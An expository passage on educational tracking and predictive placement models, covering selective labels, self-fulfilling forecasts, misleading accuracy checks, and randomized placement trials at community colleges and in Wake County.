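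The calculation assumes that reaching the cutoff affects a student's final track only through the teacher's advice. But De Ree and colleagues found evidence that secondary schools also used the scores directly when placing students. A good score might also encourage a student to aim higher later, even if the teacher refused to change the advice. Ichino and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method that allows for such effects, and the minimum figures stayed much the same.

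### Weighing the two mistakes

Whether the additional moves were worthwhile depends on how bad it is to start in a track and then drop out of it. Ichino and colleagues add the two mistakes together:

total loss = share of students wrongly kept down + *w* × share wrongly moved up

Here *w* is the harm of wrongly moving a student up relative to the harm of wrongly keeping one down, so the two mistakes are equally bad when *w* is 1. For every 100 students at the cutoff, letting teachers use the scores prevented about 5.9 wrongful moves up and caused about 5.1 cases of wrongly keeping a student down. On these figures, the harm prevented and the harm caused nearly balance when *w* is 1. At lower values of *w*, using the scores is better.

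Ichino and colleagues argue that *w* should be well below 1 because a student who drops back loses some time, while a helpable student whose teacher advises the easier track may lose income for life. Across all tracks combined, they could not reject the hypothesis that using the scores reduces the total loss, even when *w* was 1.

The case is weaker for some tracks. For students with HAVO advice, the researchers rejected the hypothesis when *w* was above about 0.3. They consider such a weight implausibly high, but at 0.3 a little over three failed moves do as much harm as one missed chance, which a reasonable person might accept. Their formula also gives the same weight to every student wrongly kept down, although always-high students finish the harder track anyway.

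A harder track may not always be better for a student who can finish it, although the analysis assumes it is. *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment* (2019) estimates how attending the higher track affected the wages of Dutch students at three boundaries between tracks. The higher track raised wages by about 15% at one boundary and 5% at another, but lowered them by about 12% at the third. If those estimates are right, some students who finished a harder track would have earned more after an easier one.

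### Low-income and immigrant students

Among students at the cutoff who belonged to the same group (helpable, always high or always low), teachers were more likely to raise their advice for immigrants than for natives. Just below the cutoff, there was no significant difference. Ichino and colleagues think a good score changes a teacher's opinion of an immigrant student more, presumably because the teacher's first opinion was lower. The raised advice benefits helpable and always-high immigrants, but it also moves more always-low immigrants into tracks they can't finish.

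Differences by income were narrower. Among students with advice for an academic track, teachers treated those from households below and above the median income about equally. Among those with vocational advice, teachers were somewhat more likely to raise the advice of poorer students who had reached the cutoff. Just below the cutoff, where teachers are supposed to change advice only in exceptional cases, they were more likely to do so for richer students. Ichino and colleagues suggest that better-off parents may put pressure on teachers. They found no difference between boys and girls.

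Nobody can see which group a student belongs to, so these comparisons rest on a stronger assumption than the earlier ones. The assumption is that the records include everything relevant that teachers considered when deciding whether to raise the advice. If teachers also considered behaviour in class, which the records don't include, the true differences could be larger or smaller than the estimates.

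### When a lower track does less harm

Schools could copy some features of the Kenyan trial. If the lower group covers the same core topics, with more practice and simpler examples, a student who catches up can still join the higher group. Moving up is much harder after a year of the kind of workbooks Oakes described. Schools can also share their best teachers between the groups. If the higher group gets all the best teachers, the lower group's lessons may be at the right level but badly taught.

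Easy transfer between tracks can make a wrong placement less harmful. Many Dutch schools have mixed classes that postpone the final choice of track for a year or two. Students can also finish one track and then enter the next, though de Ree and colleagues note that this typically takes an extra year, costs about €10,000 and delays their first job. In Germany, students on the borderline between tracks have tended to end up with similar results whichever track they started in, which researchers attribute to later chances to switch.

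New routes upward can also help. In *De-tracking at the margin*, Matthewes and Borgna (2025) found that opening new vocational high schools in Germany raised educational attainment. The schools gave students from lower tracks another way to continue their general education. Matthewes and Borgna think this made moving up seem less burdensome to students who developed late, and kept some in general education who would otherwise have started vocational training.

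Permission to transfer may not be enough, however. The Dutch system already allows a good deal of movement between tracks, yet de Ree and colleagues found many students who reached the harder track only if they had started there. In their model, these students are prepared enough at twelve to keep up in a demanding class, but not able enough to catch up after several years of easier lessons. A right to move up would help them little without extra teaching in the material the lower track left out.

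## How a placement model learns from its own decisions

A college that uses a placement model creates much of the data used to train the next model. Its placements determine which students get the chance to show they can pass the higher course, and may also change how well students do. When the college retrains the model, both effects influence the new forecasts.

### Results missing from the records

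Suppose a college admits students with a school mark of at least 60 to its higher maths course. The six students below are invented.

| Student | School mark | Track | Would pass the higher course | Result in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 85 | Higher | Yes | Pass |
| Bella | 75 | Higher | Yes | Pass |
| Chen | 62 | Higher | No | Fail |
| Dina | 58 | Lower | Yes | None |
| Emil | 50 | Lower | No | None |
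| Fay | 45 | Lower | Yes | None |

A real college could learn only from the last column, where high marks go with passing and a mark of 62 goes with failing. A model that extends this pattern to lower marks will predict that Dina, Emil and Fay would all fail, although two of them would pass. The college can't discover this mistake from its records, because they would look the same if all three would fail.

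This problem, called selective labels, also occurs outside education. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble those left out. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. For example, if the college has never admitted anyone with a mark below 60 to the higher course, that course has no students like Fay to give more weight to.

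A college can still use its records to test a stricter rule, because it has results for everyone that rule would admit. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* did this with Danish admissions, comparing methods only for a policy that would admit fewer students. It could not assess how well its models would work for applicants the colleges had turned away. The looser rule that an underplaced student needs is much harder to test.

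Because the college sees results only for the students it admits, some of the model's mistakes last longer than others. If the model overrates a group, the college admits its members, sees many of them fail, and can correct the forecast. If the model underrates a group, the college admits few of its members and collects little evidence that the forecast is too low. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) analyses firms that learn about workers' skills only from the people they hire. Such firms can go on underestimating a group indefinitely, even if the group started out equal to the others and nobody is prejudiced.

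Retraining can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example that is easy to adapt to placement. Suppose 10% of applicants have taken an extra maths class, but everyone would pass the higher course with or without it. A simple model can give the extra class a weight of zero or more. If the college had everyone's results, the best weight would be zero. But if the weight starts slightly above zero, the college admits only the 10% who took the class. They all pass, and retraining raises the weight to the highest value allowed.

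The example is artificial, because most models could also learn that nearly everyone passes. But placement has no effect on how well students do in this example, so the error comes entirely from missing results.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lowest and highest plausible chance of success for each rejected person, then choosing the model that performs best in the worst case. In their lending experiments, this method performed almost as well as retraining with everyone's results. Its guarantee weakens as an institution rejects more people or knows less about them.

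### Predictions that change the results

Even if a college has results for every student, its forecasts might have influenced those results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they affect the outcomes they predict. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

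The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. The 2020 paper proves that repeated retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the outcomes. Retraining a stable model on the outcomes it helped to produce gives the same model again.

A stable model may still be bad for students. The paper uses an example about a biased coin to show how stability and accuracy can differ, and the following invented case adapts it. Half of a college's students come from richer families and half from poorer ones. Without a model, 60% of the richer students and 40% of the poorer ones would pass. Once the college uses a model, the pass rate rises 2 points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and falls 2 points for every 10 points it is below.

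| Model | Forecasts (richer, poorer) | Pass rates (richer, poorer) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for everyone | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 0.250 |
| Trained on the old records | 60%, 40% | 62%, 38% | 0.236 |
| Stable | 62.5%, 37.5% | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.234 |
| Lowest error | 66.7%, 33.3% | 63.3%, 36.7% | 0.233 |

A college that starts with the old records will forecast 60% and 40%, then see pass rates of 62% and 38%. Each retraining brings the forecasts closer to 62.5% and 37.5%, where they match the pass rates exactly. By then, fewer of the poorer students pass than before the college had a model.

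The model with the lowest error widens the difference between the groups, which makes each student's result easier to predict. A college most concerned about its poorer students would prefer the first row, which has the least accurate forecasts. The overall pass rate is 50% in every row, so the choice depends on who should gain, which can't be decided by measuring accuracy.

Retraining can also settle on the model with the largest error, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example.

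### Low expectations that confirm themselves

A forecast could also change results by giving people less reason to prepare. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how this could happen in employment, even when groups start out identical. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training before they meet an employer. The employer sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not who has trained, and then decides who gets the better job.

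Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The better job is worth 9 to any worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in both groups. Trained workers get a good test result a third of the time and a middling one otherwise. Untrained workers get a middling result a third of the time and a bad one otherwise. Employers give the better job to anyone who has at least a 50% chance of being trained.

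| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom employers believe to be trained | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a worker with a middling result is trained | 75% | 46% |
| Does a middling result earn the better job? | Yes | No |
| Chance of the better job with training | 100% | 33% |
| Chance of the better job without training | 33% | 0% |
| Value of training (difference in chance × 9) | 6 | 3 |
| Share who find training worth its cost | 60% | 30% |

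The employers' beliefs about both groups are correct. But if they believed that 60% of group B had trained, they would accept middling results from its members. Training would then be worth 6 to those members, and 60% of them would train. Employers would also gain, because they would have more trained workers to choose from. The difference between the groups is not due to lower ability in group B.

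More accurate beliefs would not break this loop, because the beliefs are already accurate. One employer among many could not break it either, because workers train before they know who will hire them. But Coate and Loury add in a footnote that an employer who dealt with its own workforce and understood the loop would try different promotion standards to test whether its beliefs were valid. A school is in much the same position, because it places its own pupils.

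Requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate can end the loop or keep it going. Employers who still doubt group B may meet the requirement by promoting its members on weak test results, which gives those members less reason to train.

The theory applies to placement only if students work less when they think they have little chance of a place, and some may not know that a cutoff exists. A model that ignores groups would also apply one standard to everyone, unless it included each student's school, in which case students at some schools would need better marks than students at others. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) extends the theory to models that learn from several facts about each person and to groups whose records differ.

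### How a gap could grow over cohorts

A short calculation shows how such effects could build up. Let *b*(*t*) be the gap in average results between students from richer and poorer families that a model learns from cohort *t*. The gap in the next cohort is:

*b*(*t* + 1) = *b*0 + *k* × *b*(*t*)

Here *b*0 is the gap that would exist without any placement effect, and *k* is the share of the learned gap that placement passes on to the next cohort. Suppose *b*0 is 4 points, *k* is 0.5, and the first model learns from students whom no model had placed.

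| Model | Gap it learns | Gap among the students it places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Third | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 7.5 | 7.75 | 0.25 |

The gap approaches *b*0 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 8 points. Each model fits its training data, and its forecast for the next cohort is more accurate than the previous model's. A college that monitored only accuracy would conclude its models were improving, even as the gap doubled. At 8 points, placement would account for half of the gap, but the records would show only the total.

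The outcome depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is 0, placement passes nothing on and the gap stays at 4. If *k* is 1, the gap grows by 4 points with every cohort. If *k* is above 1, the gap grows by a larger amount each time, which couldn't continue for long on a test with a maximum score. If the lower track helps students catch up, *k* is negative. At −0.5, the gap goes from 4 to 2, 3 and 2.5, and settles near 2.7, below where it started.

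These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that *b*0 and *k* stay the same for every cohort, that the college retrains only on the latest cohort, and that it has comparable results for every student, so there are no selective labels. It also assumes that teaching, admissions and the cutoff's effects don't otherwise change.

Learning from several cohorts at once would slow the growth without changing its final level. Schools may also wait years for the results. Perdomo and colleagues, in their study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings, report that the state's 2020–21 model for eighth graders learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A loop in such a system might take decades to develop fully.

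*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a similar process in a system that recommends online content. The model was unbiased at first, and each recommendation made a user more likely to respond well to the content. After many rounds of retraining, the model predicted the recorded responses but overstated one group's real interest and understated the other's.

### Why accuracy checks miss the loop

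Colleges usually check whether forecasts match later results and whether students with higher scores do better. A self-fulfilling model can pass both tests.

In an extreme case, students would pass at whatever rate the college forecasts. Forecasting 50% for everyone and forecasting 90% for everyone would then both be perfectly calibrated, but far more students would pass with the 90% forecast. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that it is always possible to find forecasts that influence outcomes and still match them, even within every group an auditor chooses to examine. Yet such forecasts may explain none of the variation in people's outcomes.

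The other check often uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen student who succeeded had a higher score than a randomly chosen student who didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Suppose half of a college's students have strong records and half have weak ones. At first they all start in college-level maths, and 80% of those with strong records and 60% of those with weak records pass it within two years. The college then starts sending students with weak records to a remedial course, and only 40% of them pass college-level maths within two years. The AUC of a model that ranks students by their records rises from 0.62 to 0.71. The model looks better because the new policy has harmed the students it already ranked lower.

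van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, found this pattern in medical decisions. In their hypothetical example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the shortest expected survival. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Those patients die sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

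A rising AUC can also be a sign of benefit. In the simple cases analysed, with two groups and one treatment, the meaning of a rise depended on who got the treatment before the model was used. If everyone used to get it and the model takes it away from people with poor forecasts, a rise means harm. If nobody used to get it and the model gives it to people with good forecasts, a rise means benefit. A rise should therefore worry a college that uses a model to restrict a course once open to everyone, but it would be welcome at a college that uses one to select students for a new course.

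### Checks that can find it

Randomly assigning students near the cutoff is the most reliable way to check how placement affects them. Suppose a college takes 200 students whose forecast chance of passing college-level maths is between 50% and 60%, and assigns half of them by lot to that course and half to a remedial course. Within two years, 55 of the first group pass college-level maths, compared with 40 of the second. The forecast of about 55% was right for students who started in the higher course, but starting in the remedial course lowered the pass rate by about 15 percentage points. With so few students, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, so a college might have to pool several years of results.

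The lottery also supplies results that the records would otherwise lack. Bergman and colleagues used random assignment this way in their New York trial and found that missing results seriously distorted forecasts for English but hardly affected those for maths. A lottery is easiest to justify near the cutoff, where the college is least sure which course is better, but the college learns little from a lottery there about students with much lower scores. Without a lottery, a college can compare students just above and just below the cutoff, as researchers did with the Dutch test.

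Colleges can also follow students who entered the higher course despite a low score, perhaps because a teacher or parent insisted. If they pass much more often than the model predicted, its forecasts are probably too low. But a teacher may have insisted because the student was unusually determined, so other students with the same score might do worse. Colleges therefore need to record who overruled the score and why.

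Comparing results under different cutoffs is also useful. If a college lowers its cutoff from 60% to 50%, students with a forecast of 55% will start in the higher course instead of the lower one. If they do better on a common test than earlier students with the same forecast, the lower course may have been holding the earlier students back. A new teacher or an easier test could produce the same improvement, so it helps to compare several colleges that changed their cutoffs at different times.

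### What researchers have measured in education

There is little direct evidence of these loops in education. No study appears to have followed a placement model through several rounds of retraining and measured how much of the gap it learned came from its own placements.

The Wisconsin study comes closest to measuring whether a label changes results. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, because it should bring help that prevents the predicted dropout. Their estimate for the high-risk label was in that direction. So was their estimate for labeling a student moderate rather than low risk, which was a rise of about 2 percentage points in on-time graduation. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The labels were meant to bring extra help, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a score that sends students to an easier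 course. The study also did not measure how the labels affected later models.

Recent work on student prediction mostly identifies the danger without measuring it. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can reduce the support that staff offer, and recommends measuring whether labelling helps or harms the student. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a system that updates risk labels regularly, so that a label can change when the student's record does. The system hides the labels from students, but advisers still see them.

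*Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention* (2025) retrained a model after students had received support. The retrained model predicted higher exam scores for all five students who provided feedback. However, these predictions don't show that exam results improved, and five students are too few to establish a pattern.

### Predicting success and predicting benefit

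Most placement models predict whether a student will succeed in the higher course. But choosing the better track for a student requires a comparison:

benefit = chance of success after starting in the higher track − chance of success after starting in the lower track.

Cara, the student who has forgotten most of her algebra, has only a 40% chance of passing college-level maths if she starts it now, but the benefit of starting now instead of taking a remedial course first is 15 points. Suppose Leo has a 70% chance if he starts now and a 75% chance after a good remedial course, a benefit of −5 points. A college with a cutoff of 60% would put Leo in the higher track and Cara in the lower one. Even though the forecasts are correct, both students would be more likely to pass if their placements were swapped.

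Athey, Keleher and Spiess show how much the two goals can differ in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023). They analysed an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017, the messages raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. When only some students could be contacted, choosing those least likely to apply worked very poorly, because the messages did more for students who already had a middling or high chance of applying. Contacting the best-chosen half of students, starting with those in the middle, would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of contacting everyone.

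Reminders are much simpler than courses, so this doesn't show which students gain from a higher track. Bergman and colleagues studied that question using students whom two placement systems would have placed differently, one in a college-level course and the other in a remedial one. Each student had been randomly assigned to one of the systems. They estimated which course would help each student earn more credits. Placing students by that benefit instead of by their chance of passing would change the placements of 63% of students in maths and 21% in English, and put nearly everyone in college-level courses. The best placements might be different for a college that cared more about grades or whether students later graduate.

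Without an experiment, estimates of benefit require stronger assumptions. *Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Personalized Education* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 12,640 American students to recommend a maths course for each year of high school. Its method compares students with similar histories who took different courses. It assumes that the records include everything that influenced both course choice and results, but they lack, for example, a measure of maths anxiety.

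The method also assumes that one student's placement doesn't affect another's results, an assumption Pan and colleagues consider almost untenable in a school. If a model moved many students into a harder course, their classmates, teachers and class sizes would change. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as advice about one additional student and do not claim to have found the best placements.

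Selective labels affect these recommendations too. Pan and colleagues exclude courses that students with a similar history rarely took, because there is too little data to estimate the benefit. They warn against treating such a course as unsuitable for those students. If a school made this mistake with geometry, it would never recommend the course to the kind of student it had always kept out.

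## Trials of placement by predictive model

A trial can show how students would have done in the other track by placing similar students differently at random, which school records can't do. Researchers have run such trials at 12 American community colleges, which are two-year colleges that admit almost anyone who has finished high school. Seven of the colleges, all in New York, used a predictive model. A school district in North Carolina replaced teachers' discretion with a predicted chance of passing algebra, and its cutoff allows a similar comparison.

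### How the New York trial worked

Bergman and colleagues studied 12,526 students who entered seven colleges of the State University of New York between 2016 and 2018. The usual system placed students by their scores on the ACCUPLACER test. For each college, the researchers built placement models from the records of earlier students who had gone straight into college-level courses. The models predicted a new student's chance of earning a C or better.

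The main inputs were high school grades, placement test scores, years since high school, and whether the student had an ordinary diploma or a GED, a certificate earned by exam. Some colleges added class rank, SAT scores or results from New York's state exams. None of the models used race, gender or family income. The researchers also tried adding the student's high school, which could have been a proxy for family background, but it barely improved the forecasts and they left it out of the final models.

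The models were simple weighted sums, because the colleges' placement software could handle little else. In one maths model, each extra point of high school average (out of 100) raised the forecast by 3 percentage points. Each extra point on the algebra test, which ran from 20 to 120, raised it by 0.4. Ten points of high school average therefore had the same effect as about 75 points on the test. Having a GED instead of a diploma lowered the forecast by 19 percentage points.

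The forecasts were still weak. Among students in college-level courses, test scores explained about 10% of the variation in who succeeded in maths and less than 1% in English. High school grades typically explained another 10% in each subject. The colleges had no high school average on record for 37% of the students in the trial, so the models used an estimated value.

Faculty at each college chose the cutoffs, using a spreadsheet that showed the likely results of each option. In the researchers' hypothetical example, the existing English test places 40% of students in the college-level course, and 60% of those pass. A model with a cutoff of 45% places 75% of students in the course, with the same pass rate. The pass rate is higher than the cutoff because most of the admitted students have forecasts well above 45%. Faculty generally chose cutoffs that would keep pass rates where they were,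 which meant admitting more students. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of a better forecast and more places in the college-level course.

The placement software randomly assigned students to placement by the test or by the model. Neither students nor instructors knew which system had made the decision. The researchers recorded what each system would have decided for every student, so they could identify the students whose placement depended on the random assignment.

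### Placements, credits and pass rates

In the group assigned to the model, 23% of students received a different maths placement from the one the test would have given them, and 55% received a different English placement. In maths, 15% of the group moved up and 8% moved down, while in English 49% moved up and 6% moved down.

The table shows what happened in the first term.

| | Placed by the test | Change with the model, in percentage points |
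|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | +6.6 |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 |
| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 |

Enrolment rose by less than placement partly because students could put off the course and take other subjects first.

Students in the model group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than the test group, which averaged 3.5. They also earned 0.56 more college credits than the test group's average of 16.8, though this gain narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among students whom the trial placed in both subjects, the gain was 1.3 credits and clearly significant.

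Pass rates barely changed. Students in the test group passed 64% of the college credits they attempted, compared with 63% in the model group. In first-term English, the pass rate among those enrolled appears to have fallen slightly, from about 62% to 60%, based on the figures in the table. College administrators had worried that pass rates might drop for some groups, but no group had a statistically significant fall after allowing for the number of comparisons.

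The model was also better than the test at predicting who would pass. Students who entered college-level English passed 53% of the credits they attempted when only the model had recommended the course, compared with 41% when only the test had. In maths, the figures were 50% and 40%.

The model cost colleges about $140 more per student than the test alone, largely because staff often had to enter high school transcripts by hand. Students saved an average of about $150 by taking fewer remedial courses. In English, colleges could probably have dropped the test, since leaving out its scores would have changed only 5% to 8% of placements, compared with 18% in maths.

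### Who moved up

The model raised placement in college-level English by 39 percentage points for Black students, 31 for Hispanic students and 30 for White students. In maths, placement rose by 11 points for White students, 5 for Black students and 4 for Hispanic students. It rose by 14 points for women and hardly at all for men.

The results by income were mixed. Placement in college-level English rose by 29 points among students with Pell Grants, which are federal aid for lower-income students, and by 35 points among other students. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But remedial credits fell more among Pell recipients, who also earned 1.3 more college credits, while other students earned no more than before.

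Scott-Clayton and colleagues had predicted that replacing tests with high school records would roughly halve Black students' share of college-level English classes. But they assumed that the number of remedial places would stay roughly constant, so one student could move up only if another moved down. The New York colleges instead greatly increased the number of students in college-level English. A similar model could have a very different effect at a college with no room for more students in the higher course.

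### The gap between equally capable students

A difference in placement rates between two groups may reflect a real difference in readiness. Bergman and colleagues therefore compared students who would have had the same result in the college-level course. Their measure averages two gaps:

placement gap = (gap among students who would pass × share who would pass) + (gap among students who would not pass × share who would not pass).

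Suppose 60% of all students would pass the higher course. Among students who would pass, a college places 70% of White students and 50% of Black students in that course, a gap of 20 points. Among students who would not pass, it places 35% and 25%, a gap of 10 points. The overall gap is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 points.

Selective labels usually make this gap impossible to calculate, but the researchers could estimate its range at one college in the trial. There, 99% of students qualified for college-level English under at least one of the two systems, and 93% qualified for college-level maths. Because the researchers had assigned students to a system at random, they could observe how a random sample of these students did in the college-level course. For students who qualified under neither system, they calculated the gap twice, first assuming that all of them would pass and then that none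 would.

| Gap in favour of White students, in percentage points | Placed by the test | Placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black students, maths | 15 to 19 | 6 to 7 |
| Hispanic students, maths | 14 to 15 | 1 to 2 |
| Black students, English | 21 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic students, English | 13 | 0 |

Under the model, the gaps for Hispanic students in maths and for Black students in English were too small to distinguish from zero. In maths, the test also put women about 13 points behind equally capable men, while the model put them about 2 points behind.

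All of these figures come from that one college, so the other six may have had larger or smaller gaps. In English, the estimated gap for Hispanic students was zero with no sampling error, which would happen if the model placed every White and Hispanic student in the college-level course. Placing them all there would eliminate the gap however inaccurate the model's forecasts were. The maths result is better evidence that the model treated equally capable students more alike.

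The measure also counts placing more White students in a course they will fail as an advantage for them. If failing harms them, part of the gap is not a disadvantage for Black students.

### Forecasts for students the test would have rejected

At the same college, the researchers measured how much selective labels harm a model's forecasts. They trained one model only on students whose test scores would have admitted them, as a college without a trial would have to do, and another on students from both sides of the test's cutoff. They then compared the forecasts with results not used to train either model.

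| Average squared error | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on students the test would have admitted | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Trained on students from both sides of the cutoff | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Forecasting a 50% chance for everyone always gives an error of 0.25, so the English model trained on the usual records did worse than a forecast made with no information about students. The two English models also disagreed about who was likely to pass. Their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.94 in maths. The test may explain some of the difference between subjects, because scores on it were related to later success in maths but hardly at all in English.

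This comparison used only about 900 students in English, and the models that colleges used in the trial were better than the test at predicting who would pass.

Bergman and colleagues expected few students to gain from remedial courses (10% in maths and 6% in English), and these were not always the weakest students. In maths, they had higher high school averages than other students (81 compared with 78) and higher algebra scores (60 compared with 46). In English, those expected to gain had lower high school averages than the rest. The estimates provide little information about students whom both systems would have sent to remedial courses.

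### Twelve colleges over nine semesters

*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combines the New York data with data from a trial at four colleges in Minnesota and one in Wisconsin, known as the Great Lakes colleges. The combined data cover 29,999 students over nine semesters.

The Great Lakes colleges used thresholds instead of a predictive model. Faculty set a threshold for each of several measures, and a student who reached any one of them could enter the college-level course. The measures included high school grades, standardised tests and a questionnaire about motivation or perseverance. The required grade average was between 2.3 and 3.0 out of 4. A student who had passed the placement test could not be moved down.

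For most students, the choice of system made no difference.

| What the two systems would decide | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the college-level course | 43% | 19% |
| Only the new system chooses it (moved up) | 28% | 15% |
| Only the test chooses it (moved down, New York only) | 3% | 4% |
| Both choose the remedial course | 25% | 62% |

Students who moved up did better than similar students who stayed in the remedial course. After nine semesters, 37.1% of those who stayed had passed a college-level English course, and moving up raised this share by 7.6 percentage points. In maths, 24.6% of those who stayed had passed a college-level course, and moving up raised the share by 8.1 points. Students who moved up also earned about two more college credits. They were about 1.5 points more likely to earn a qualification or transfer to a four-year college, but this difference could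 easily be due to chance.

The effect on passing was largest in the first semester, when students in remedial courses had not yet had a chance to take college-level courses. It then shrank a little and levelled off, so the students who started in remedial courses never fully caught up. More than half of the additional credits came from subjects other than maths and English. Litschwartz and colleagues suggest this is partly because some colleges don't let students take courses such as sociology until they have finished remedial English.

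In English, moving students down cut the share who passed a college-level course by 7 points, from 37.2%, and the share who earned a qualification or transferred by 5 points, from 15.9%. In maths, the estimated drops were 3.4 and 0.9 points, but neither was statistically significant.

The researchers found no effect on credits or qualifications when they averaged over all students, including the majority whose placement stayed the same. Bergman and colleagues had found a small average gain in credits in New York. The Great Lakes colleges supplied more than half of the students in the combined study, and their new rule moved up only 15% of students in English, compared with 44% in New York.

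### Whether access mattered more than accuracy

Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the new systems helped because they sent more students straight to college-level courses, not because they predicted more accurately. If accuracy had been the reason, the students whom the new systems moved down should have gained too.

The New York results also help show whether the model was good at finding students who would gain from the college-level course. If it had been, the course should have helped the students the model selected more than those the test selected. The table shows how much starting in the college-level course raised each group's chance of passing that course within nine semesters.

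| Gain from the higher placement, in percentage points | Students only the model would place higher | Students only the test would place higher |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Maths | 5.3 | 3.4 |

These differences are well within the margin of error. The model selected students who were more likely to pass, but there is no sign that it selected students who would benefit more. This supports the conclusion about access, at least for students whom the two systems placed differently. It is also consistent with how the models were trained, which was to predict only success, not benefit.

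The Great Lakes results support the same conclusion. Moving students up raised the share who passed college-level English by 14.9 percentage points there, compared with 5.0 in New York, even though the Great Lakes rule was only a set of thresholds. However, the colleges in the two trials moved up different kinds of students, and in the Great Lakes trial alone there was no clear effect on total credits or qualifications.

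Accuracy could still matter in other ways. A better forecast let the New York faculty admit many more students without a large fall in pass rates, and they might otherwise have refused to admit so many. Neither trial included a group placed by the old test with a lower cutoff, which would have shown how much of the gain a college could get without any new information.

The conclusion also can't be extended to every student. Both systems would have sent 62% of the maths students to remedial courses, and the trials don't show how those students would have done in the college-level course. California's community colleges have since gone further and removed most remedial courses.

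Litschwartz and colleagues report that weaker students gained at least as much from moving up as stronger ones. In their table, the gain in English is 13.9 points for students with a high school average below 3.0 and 5.5 for those above it. But the same table shows that, among students who stayed in the remedial course, those with lower averages passed more often than those with higher averages, 44% compared with 30%. This would be surprising, and it suggests that the two columns are swapped. If so, weaker students gained 5.5 points in English and 5.0 in maths, and neither gain was statistically significant at the usual level.

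The alternative to the college-level course has also changed. In these trials, students had to finish the remedial course before starting the college-level one. Many colleges now let students take a support course alongside the college-level one, so a lower placement may do them less harm. The research centre behind both studies has announced new trials at such colleges.

### How much of the result the placement caused

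The trials provide direct evidence of self-fulfilling assignment. Among students whom only the new system would have moved up, about 37 in every 100 passed college-level English after starting in the remedial course, and about 45 in every 100 did so after starting in the college-level one. If the remedial course didn't enable anyone to pass who would otherwise have failed, these students divide into the same groups as the Dutch pupils:

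- About 37 in 100 would pass wherever they started, like Noor.
- About 8 in 100 would pass only if they started in the college-level course, like Eva.
- About 55 in 100 would not pass either way, like Finn.

Of every 100 remedial students, 63 never passed, and about 8 of those 63, or one in eight, would have passed if they had not been placed in the remedial course. A college that saw only the remedial students might conclude that the test had been right about all 63. If the course also enabled some students to pass who otherwise would not have, then it held back more than 8, because each student it helped offsets one it held back in the total.

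The predictive model had a similar effect on the students it moved down. About 30% of them passed college-level English, compared with 37% of similar students whom the test had placed directly in that course. Their lower pass rate would have seemed to confirm the model's low forecasts.

The trials did not examine what happens when a college trains its next model on the results of placement. The New York models were trained only on students who had gone straight into college-level courses, so a student's failure after a remedial course would not have entered the training data. If a college retrained the model this way, missing results would be a bigger problem than results that the placement had changed.

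The trials also don't test what happens when teachers see a student's score. Instructors didn't know which system had placed a student, so a low forecast from the model could not have changed how they treated that student in class.

### Algebra in Wake County

Wake County, North Carolina, began using a predicted score to make a placement decision that had largely been left to people. In 2009–10, only 30% of the district's eighth graders took Algebra I, and Black, Hispanic and low-income students were less likely to take it than others. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* that officials suspected teachers and counsellors of overlooking capable students because of their race or class. The district did not want to put everyone in algebra, because some students would not be ready.

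From 2010–11, the district used a model from the software company SAS to predict each student's chance of passing the state algebra exam. The only inputs were the student's earlier state test scores. The district recommended students with a predicted chance of at least 70% for a faster maths sequence that led to algebra in eighth grade. About 80% of students qualified.

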